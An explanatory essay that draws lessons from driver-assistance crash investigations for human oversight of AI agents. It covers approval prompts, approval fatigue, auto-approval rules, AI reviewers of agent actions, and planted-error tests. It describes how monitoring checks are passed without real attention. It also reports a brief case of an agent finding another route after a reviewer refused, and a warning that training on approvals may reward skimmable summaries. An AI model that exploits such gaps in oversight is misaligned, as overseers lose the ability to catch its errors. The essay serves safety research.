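# Lessons from driver-assistance crash investigations for classifying and overseeing AI agents

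## Driver assistance, the agencies that investigate it, and AI agents

Many cars on sale today can steer and control their own speed on a highway while the driver watches the road. Engineers call this partial driving automation, or Level 2. The driver stays responsible and must be able to take over at any moment. Since 2016, two US federal agencies have investigated crashes in which this supervision failed, and their files are now a detailed public record of how people supervise a machine that usually works.

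Users of AI agents are in a similar position. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account, often with a person who is meant to oversee it. Two ideas for governing agents, grading systems by autonomy level and requiring companies to report incidents, have already been applied to vehicles. How useful that experience is for writing rules for agents depends on how similar the two cases are.

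### What a Level 2 system does and what it leaves to the driver

A Level 2 system combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets, and slows the car to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers the car along the middle of its lane.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, published the fullest public account of such a system in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which examines Ford's BlueCruise after two fatal crashes. BlueCruise has two modes. In one, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, and the system will run on any road with clear lane markings and suitable width and curves. The other lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways that have dedicated entrance and exit ramps and detailed digital maps.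 Ford says BlueCruise operates on 97% of US and Canadian highways without intersections or traffic signals (Shepardson, 2026). Even in hands-free mode, drivers must keep their eyes on the road. A camera on the steering column tracks their gaze, and the car alerts them if they look away for five continuous seconds.

Tesla sells the other two products relevant here. Autopilot, the older one, combines the same two functions as BlueCruise. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles turns and junctions on city streets, but it is also a Level 2 system, so drivers must keep watching and be ready to take over at any time, as Condon (2026) pointed out in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*.

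*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, divides real-time driving into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. A Level 2 system performs the first two and has only a limited ability to detect and respond to hazards. The driver does everything else, supervises the system, and decides when to switch it on or off. Under the standard, formal requests for the person to take over are a feature of Level 3, so a Level 2 driver may have to notice trouble unaided.

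It is doubtful that Level 2 features make driving safer. Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which many of the same cars have, do reduce crashes. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 features with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance systems, and found that the Level 2 cars did not have a lower crash rate. NTSB cites the result as part of growing evidence that Level 2 is mainly a convenience. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems might do better.

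### The six levels

SAE's scale runs from 0 to 5. It grades features, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip.

| Level | SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
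| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operational design domain, in the last column, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. At Levels 3 and 4 the system itself permits engagement only inside its domain, while at Level 2 the standard leaves the driver to judge whether switching the system on is appropriate.

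Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while engaged. A person using a Level 3 system may stop watching the road but must respond when the system asks for help, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. At Levels 4 and 5 no one needs to stand by. Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals with which a passenger could intervene, as a driver must be able to do at Level 2. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA (2026).

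The scale describes the role a design assigns to the person, whether or not the person performs it. Critics have faulted the scale for this and other reasons.

### Two agencies with different powers

NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate. According to its publication *The Investigative Process*, it handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year but only about 60 road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents combined. Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so a full NTSB investigation of a car crash is rare. The resulting report can show in great detail how a failure happened, but it cannot show how common that failure is.

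Investigators first collect evidence from the scene, then gather vehicle data and records and conduct interviews. NTSB can make companies formal parties to the case, which gives its staff access to their expertise. Specialists then reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a report, which a senior official or the Board adopts. The agency aims to finish within 12 to 24 months; the Ford report took about 25.

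NTSB's main product is the probable cause, a formal finding on why the accident happened. NTSB does not use it to assign fault or legal liability, and US law keeps the agency's reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. The probable cause can still include factors other than the driver's conduct. In one of the Ford cases, NTSB put the driver's failure to respond first and listed Ford's poor integration of its speed controls as a contributing factor. NTSB then addresses safety recommendations to manufacturers, regulators and states and tracks their replies, but as the news outlet KTVZ explained, it cannot require them to act.

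The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets federal safety standards for vehicles but relies on manufacturers to certify that their cars meet them. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day the service began. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about safety defects and fix them free of charge. In 2019, NHTSA's defects office received 75,267 consumer complaints, opened 88 formal investigations and oversaw 966 recalls, according to the agency's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Recalls outnumber investigations because manufacturers often recall vehicles after informal discussions, before any formal investigation begins.

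If NHTSA opens a case, it may start with a preliminary evaluation, which it tries to finish in eight months. The case may then move up to an engineering analysis, for which NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of 18 months. At the end NHTSA can seek a recall, and it can pursue civil penalties against companies that break the safety rules. It can also order companies to report crashes, as it did in its 2021 Standing General Order, which covers certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems.

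NTSB and NHTSA sometimes investigate the same crash. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reported that NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard. NHTSA began its own inquiry, one of 46 special crash investigations into Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology over a decade. It was already conducting an engineering analysis of 3.2 million Teslas. Relying on the driver's first account would have meant wrongly blaming the software, which is a good argument for recorded data.

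NTSB and NHTSA also publish different documents. NTSB issues a long final report with findings, probable cause and recommendations, and opens a public docket containing the underlying factual reports. For the Ford crashes, NTSB posted all of this on a web page for each investigation. NHTSA publishes a short opening résumé and a closing résumé for each case, along with its correspondence with the manufacturer after removing confidential business information. An opening résumé records only an allegation and the decision to look into it. For example, a one-page résumé that NHTSA (2026) issued in October gives a petitioner's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, an estimated fleet size of 1,000 vehicles, and an incident table listing four reports and no crashes.

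NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an overview of its work in this area, begins with Williston as the first fatal crash of a vehicle with driving automation engaged. The main investigations since then, with the dates of the crashes, are:

- **7 May 2016, Williston, Florida:** a Tesla on Autopilot and a tractor-semitrailer (NTSB report, 2017).
- **22 January 2018, Culver City, California:** a Tesla on Autopilot and a stationary fire truck (NTSB, 2019).
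- **23 March 2018, Mountain View, California:** a Tesla on Autopilot and a highway crash barrier (NTSB, 2020).
- **1 March 2019, Delray Beach, Florida:** a Tesla on Autopilot and a tractor-semitrailer (NTSB, 2020).
- **2021 to 2024:** NHTSA's defect investigation of Autopilot.
- **24 February 2024, San Antonio, Texas, and 3 March 2024, Philadelphia, Pennsylvania:** Fords on BlueCruise and stationary cars (one NTSB report, 2026).

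### What an AI agent is

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI emphasises that an agent completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A tool here is a function that the model can call to fetch information or to change something outside itself. Tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot that only writes replies.

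Suppose the office manager of a small firm asks an agent to check last month's supplier invoices against the bank statement and sort out any differences. The agent searches the mailbox for invoices, downloads them, and writes a short program to compare the amounts with the bank's records. It finds two mismatches, opens the accounting system in a browser to look up the original orders, and drafts an email to each supplier. Before sending the emails, it shows the manager an approval prompt, a request for permission to take the next action. The manager reads or glances at the drafts and clicks "approve".

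By late 2026, the strongest AI agents could complete software projects that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and developers were running agents both individually and in large teams. Researchers test agents on web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service, among other tasks.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it does not

The office manager and the BlueCruise driver each watch a capable system do work they used to do, and each is responsible for the result. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." The manager's suppliers will hold the firm to whatever the email says. But neither the manager nor the driver designed the means of supervision. Under SAE's standard, the manufacturer determines a feature's level, its operational design domain and its proper use, and Ford set the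 limit for looking away at five seconds. Similarly, an agent's developer decides which actions require an approval prompt, how much the prompt shows and what record is kept.

NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* traces the drivers' lapses to a general human weakness at monitoring automation, which decades of research have found in a variety of industries. If the weakness lies in people, they will still have it when they supervise AI agents, which is another reason to expect the lessons to apply. Early evidence on agents also points to confusion about the supervisor's job. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

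Unlike driver-assistance systems, AI agents have no fixed task. Driving is one task, so SAE could list its parts and say who performs each, leaving out the choice of destination because that belongs to the traveller. The same agent product may reconcile invoices and later rewrite a database, and part of its work is to determine what each job involves. Any table dividing the work between person and agent would therefore have to change with the assignment.

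An agent's user also doesn't need a licence. Drivers must pass a test and follow duties set out in traffic law, but an agent's user needs only an account. A driver is always in the car, while an agent's user may start a job and leave. The user's absence matters less than a driver's would, because an agent can stop at an approval prompt and wait an hour for an answer with little harm, while a car at 75 mph travels about 110 feet every second and can't pause until someone responds.

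Finally, an agent's errors can be harder to notice than a crash. A crash leaves wreckage, injuries and usually a police report, and even so Ford was slow to learn of crashes involving its own system. If the agent in the example matches an invoice to the wrong order, the supplier may issue an incorrect credit, and the error may be found at the end of the year or never. An agent's actions are easier to record than a driver's glances because they all pass through software, but someone has to keep the log, and no one has a reason to read it until they suspect a failure.

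## How drivers stopped supervising and why monitoring missed it

In early 2024, about a week apart, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars themselves braked or steered before impact. In both cases Ford's gaze-tracking software rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds. The cars stored enough data for the NTSB to work out how the software reached that rating.

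### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston in the centre lane of Interstate 10. BlueCruise was on, and he was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped ahead in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, though the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. The Honda driver died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries.

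An attentive driver would have had time to react. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the line of sight to the Honda was 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Two functions might have slowed the car without him. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and needless hard braking is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not detect a hazard. Ford told NTSB it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stopped car at night at that speed. The driver was therefore the only protection against a stopped car.

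The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond while distracted, likely by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to automation overreliance, or depending on an automated system so much that you stop checking it. Investigators also call this loss of vigilance "complacency." The Honda's position in a traffic lane contributed to the crash, as did the car's inability to detect the Honda.

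### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around them and lost control. Moments later a 23-year-old woman driving a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, a speed that BlueCruise permitted. The impact pushed the Elantra into the Prius, and both cars into a passing Toyota Corolla. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

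The Ford's sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. The driver's line of sight was at least 524 feet, shorter than in San Antonio. That gave her about five seconds to react at her speed and would have given her almost eight at the speed limit. The swerving car may have blocked her view for part of that time.

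NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and a blood test also found cannabis. The driver-facing camera took only one picture, two seconds before impact. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB found that the probable cause was impairment and distraction, likely by the phone, stemming from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It listed her speed and the way Ford had integrated its speed controls as contributing factors.

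This case is weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash. A driver that drunk might well hit a stopped car even when steering herself, and about 30% of US traffic deaths occur in crashes involving alcohol impairment. The case is more informative about the monitoring. Ford designed its camera system to detect only distraction, so it could not detect that a driver was drunk, and it also failed to detect the phone.

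### How short glances reset the timer

A timer enforces Ford's five-second limit on looking away, and any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally sets it back to zero. The San Antonio car stored five readings of the driver's gaze per second for the last five seconds, so it is possible to follow the timer from glance to glance:

| Seconds before impact | Driver looked at | Length of glance | Timer at end of glance |
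|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console | 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

He looked at the console for four of the five seconds and at the road for one. (One passage of NTSB's report puts his time looking at the road at 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances add up to 1 second.) No alert was due. Under this rule, a driver could look at the console for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat, spending 96% of the trip looking away without triggering an alert.

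The San Antonio driver's looks at the road were too short to be of use, although none of his looks at the console was unusually long. His longest recorded glance at the console was 1.6 seconds, within the two-second maximum that NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single glance away from the road. NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared only after drivers had looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond, and they crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no crashes. The San Antonio driver never looked at the road for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time, which is less than either group needed to respond.

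Longer looks away had already triggered two alerts, each a chime with a message on the instrument panel, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. By the second alert, the Honda was within his line of sight, less than 900 feet ahead. He must have looked up, because the alert stopped, but within three seconds he was looking at the console again. Ford's system worked as designed here but did not prevent the crash.

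The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets stricter rules for its top ratings. The system must alert drivers after they look away for three seconds. It must also detect distraction from repeated short glances once the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the count would have risen by four seconds without resetting.

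NTSB counted the two long glances that triggered the alerts, of five to eight seconds each, and concluded that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the European limit. That figure is probably too high, because the first of these glances ended with the alert 29 seconds before the crash, so most of it fell outside the 30-second period. Counting only the part inside gives roughly 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit. Whether a warning would have sounded depends on whether he looked at the road for two full seconds between the alerts, and the published data don't show whether he did.

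The three-second rule would have had a more certain effect, moving the last alert from 8 seconds before impact to between 10 and 13 seconds before, about when the Honda came into view. The earlier alert might have saved the Honda driver's life, but the Ford driver had already looked away again after one alert.

### A phone in the line of sight

In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded no glance away from the road in the last five seconds, so the timer was not the problem. In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested how the software could have produced that reading. They put a man in the driver's seat of a parked Mach-E and adjusted the seat, steering column and his posture until the camera image matched the one from the crash. He then looked at a phone he held at the top of the steering wheel. Whether the phone was upright or sideways, the software classed his gaze as "Front Windshield",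 the only zone that counts as watching the road. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the software correctly classed his gaze as directed at the instruments.

The camera on the steering column can estimate which way the driver is looking, but it cannot see what is between the steering wheel and the windscreen. A driver who holds a phone up in front of the road therefore appears to be watching the road.

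The test involved one man and one stationary car, so it cannot show what the driver was doing. Her phone records list no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone. But the test shows that she could have used the phone in that position without triggering an alert.

Ford's monitoring was decent by market standards. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had both rated BlueCruise favourably against competing systems, and NTSB considers a camera combined with a steering-wheel sensor better than the sensor alone. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP also requires systems to detect a phone held at certain positions on the steering wheel. IIHS tests whether a system detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, or a weight hung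 on the wheel to imitate a hand. The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when NTSB finished its report, which recommended one. That standard would require systems to warn drivers when their short glances away from the road add up, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it.

In both crashes, Ford's system inferred the driver's attention from the direction of their eyes, which a camera can measure. Developers of AI agents have to make a similar inference. A log can show that a user clicked "approve" and how long they took, but not whether they understood the action.

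### What 956 Autopilot crashes had in common

Tesla's older method was even less direct. Autopilot inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. On the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. In the 2018 Mountain View crash, the driver was playing a game on his phone while Autopilot steered. The NTSB treats playing the game as deliberate misuse, distinct from the mind-wandering that sets in when nothing demands attention. It found that overreliance on the automation had made the driver inattentive in every Level 2 crash it investigated before the Ford cases.

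Those were only four crashes. NHTSA's defect investigation of Autopilot, case EA22-002, covered many more. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing résumé, investigators examined 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. They set aside 489, mainly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), has the full breakdown:

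| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysed** | **467** | **13** |
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Cause or circumstances unclear | 131 | 4 |
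| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 211 frontal crashes resemble the two Ford cases. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. NHTSA also examined drivers' reactions in 135 crashes and found that they braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82%, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

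In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. After inspecting the car and the scene, NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. It found that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had played an apparent role in all 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA points out that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. They kept enough force on the wheel, or responded to enough reminders, to keep Autopilot running. Drivers could pass these checks while failing to notice a truck for five seconds, so the checks did not measure attention.

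NHTSA mainly criticized Autopilot for combining high control authority with weak means of keeping the driver involved. Autopilot took over much of the driving, and if a driver tried to adjust the steering, it resisted and then switched its steering off. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed automatically. Tesla drivers therefore had a reason not to steer, and NHTSA called the company an industry outlier. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023, and NHTSA closed the case four months later.

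The evidence for these findings is uneven. Investigators analyzed 446 of the crashes in detail, using video, data logs and other records. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's own written accounts, with video and logs for only some. NHTSA says both sets led to similar conclusions.

### Why people stop watching

Supervising a Level 2 system means watching for something that rarely happens, and laboratory studies show that people miss more road hazards when hazards are rare. NTSB reports that when Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed participants video clips, half of which contained a hazard, they could spot it 80% of the time after seeing only a quarter to half a second of footage. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of the scenes, which is still more often than a driver encounters a stopped car on a quiet interstate at night, participants missed 57% of them,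 even though the hazards were sudden and obvious.

This suggests that better automation may not make supervision easier, because supervisors expect fewer mistakes as a system makes fewer. The same could apply to AI agents, although spotting a hazard in a video clip is a different task from checking a payment or a line of code.

Studies of ordinary driving have measured what people do instead of watching the road. Researchers put instruments in cars that drivers owned or borrowed for the study, then compared driving with Level 2 on and off. Drivers spent more time handling phones and car screens with Level 2 on, according to studies by Reagan and colleagues (2021 and 2025). Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were also longer. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025) of a system that requires hands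 on the wheel, drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

The effect appears to be stronger with more capable systems. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared earlier and later systems from the same manufacturer. The later ones could steer for longer without interruption, and drivers using them engaged in considerably more non-driving activity. In an IIHS survey of people who owned Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, all three groups of owners said they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and believed it was safer to do them then than when driving manually.

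Even a driver who is looking at the road may not respond to a hazard. NTSB cites an experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which some drivers had their hands on the wheel and saw the obstacle ahead, but did not respond because they expected the car to handle it. A camera that tracks eyes and hands could not have identified these drivers.

### What crash statistics can and cannot settle

If drivers disengage this often, Level 2 might raise the crash rate, but the system also holds its lane and its distance more steadily than a tired person does. IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars, as mentioned earlier, to find out which effect is larger.

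Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 states to compare crash rates for Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) with and without Level 2. She measured crashes per mile on highways, where drivers mostly use these systems. She counted only crashes that Level 2 might prevent, which were running into the car ahead for the Rogues and drifting out of the lane for both makes. BMWs with Level 2 did not have a significantly lower crash rate than BMWs with only lane departure prevention, which steers the car back when it starts to leave its lane.

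Rogues with Level 2 crashed less on highways, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom have the system on. Something else about the cars or their buyers may explain both differences. For example, the cars could have had better or worse headlights, which the data did not show. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes.

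Cicchino did not find that Level 2 systems cause crashes either. Her study could identify which cars had a system but not whether it was on at the time of a crash, so any effect would be diluted. Earlier studies of insurance claims had the same problem, and IIHS noted that they also did not record the type of road. Some evidence favours the technology. In a field study that Cicchino cites, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with General Motors' Level 2 system engaged than when driving manually under similar conditions. Another study found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without the system.

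The crash investigations cannot fill this gap, because they contain no uneventful trips. The San Antonio driver's car had covered 11,970 miles. Investigators know where he looked in the last five seconds before the crash and have partial data for the last half hour, but nobody knows how often he had studied the screen in the same way and arrived safely. Judging how dangerous a pattern of glances is requires knowing how common it is on ordinary trips as well as before crashes. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes show that attentive drivers could have avoided or softened many collisions, but not how many miles people drove per crash or how often a driver looked up in time and corrected the system. NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the actual crash rate uncertain.

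This gap would be easier to close for AI agents. Developers could keep a sample of sessions in which nothing went wrong and compare how users behaved in them with how users behaved before a failure.

### Warnings or design

Manufacturers can reply that they told drivers what to do. Ford's manual makes drivers responsible for watching the road and advises against using any hand-held device while driving. Tesla describes Autopilot as a system that works under the driver's direct supervision. The reply has some merit, because the San Antonio driver ignored the road despite two alerts in half a minute, and drunk driving is illegal in any car.

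But Ford's manual did not say that above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control will not slow for a stationary vehicle. It did say that emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though it gave a general caution about darkness and other conditions. So a driver who had read the whole manual could still have expected the car to brake.

NTSB doubts that better information would have helped much. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, and his conversation with Ford after the crash showed that he understood the system. The agency says unfamiliarity was not a factor in either Ford crash or in its earlier Level 2 cases. That conclusion is too confident for the Philadelphia crash, because investigators never interviewed the driver and could not determine how much she had used the car. They inferred overreliance from the earlier alert and the position of the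 phone, which suggested she was trying to avoid another alert.

Experience with the system can make drivers supervise it less. A driver who has watched it handle the same quiet stretch of road fifty times has good reason to trust it there, but cannot tell that the fifty-first trip will be different. To keep that driver watching, a manual or dealership demonstration has to outweigh the evidence of those fifty trips.

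For this reason NTSB argues that manufacturers should design systems that keep drivers involved rather than rely on telling them to pay attention. Its best example is shared steering, in which the system yields to a light touch on the wheel and then carries on, so the driver and the car steer together. Systems that do this follow the lane less precisely, and Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed shared steering, but neither driver was using it in hands-free mode, and supervision depended on a camera check that a 0.2-second glance was enough to pass.

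## What is known about people supervising AI agents

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that users of AI agents, like drivers, stop checking a system that usually works. The effect is clearest when an agent asks for permission many times in a row. Most of the evidence is about programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily, and the largest data sets belong to companies that sell agents.

### What the user sees and can do

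Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical example. The user describes a task, and the agent carries it out through actions such as reading files, editing them and running commands. In manual mode, which was the default until August 2026, it stops at an approval prompt before changing a file or running a command. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or create a rule that lets similar actions run without asking. Users can also turn the prompts off, watch the log and interrupt if something looks wrong.

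Approving actions is only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also describes setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Reviewing the result alone is not enough, because an agent can write correct code and still delete the wrong files along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore treats the code and the actions as separate things for the programmer to judge.

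Approval prompts often give users little information about what they are approving. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. That paper analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not explain the action's effect. Like crash files, these reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

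### How often users approve

The best data on everyday supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

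Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

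OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. OpenAI instead sent them to a second AI model, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

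### Why a high approval rate proves little

If almost all requests are harmless, a good supervisor will approve almost all of them, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which assesses every request it receives, approved 99%.

Two users can have the same approval rate but differ in how many dangerous actions they stop. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and each user approves 97%. A careful user refuses nine of the dangerous prompts and 21 harmless ones that look suspicious. A careless user refuses 30 at random and probably stops none of the dangerous ones.

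There are signs that many users supervise agents carelessly. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge than commands, but people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

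*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes measures that would separate overreliance from justified trust. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the user catches. It could also check whether users spend longer on more complex actions, and whether they refuse actions less often as a session goes on. These measures are also workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy them without paying more attention, for example by waiting ten seconds before clicking when they know the company times reviews.

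Developers could also make agents worse by mistaking users' fatigue for trust. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training agents on user approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken supervision further.

Planting errors is the most direct of these tests. It is much easier with agents than with cars, because a developer can put a fake command in an approval prompt and never run it, while researchers can't leave a stopped car on a highway to see whether drivers notice.

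### How many errors people catch

In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

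The testers knew they were in a study and had no code of their own to lose. A programmer working on a live customer database would probably be more careful. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that users approve 97% of prompts because they have read them all and found them safe.

People with no professional software background did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 of them to approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated assistant handling email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required, spending about eight seconds on each prompt. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any recipient or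 amount. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire.

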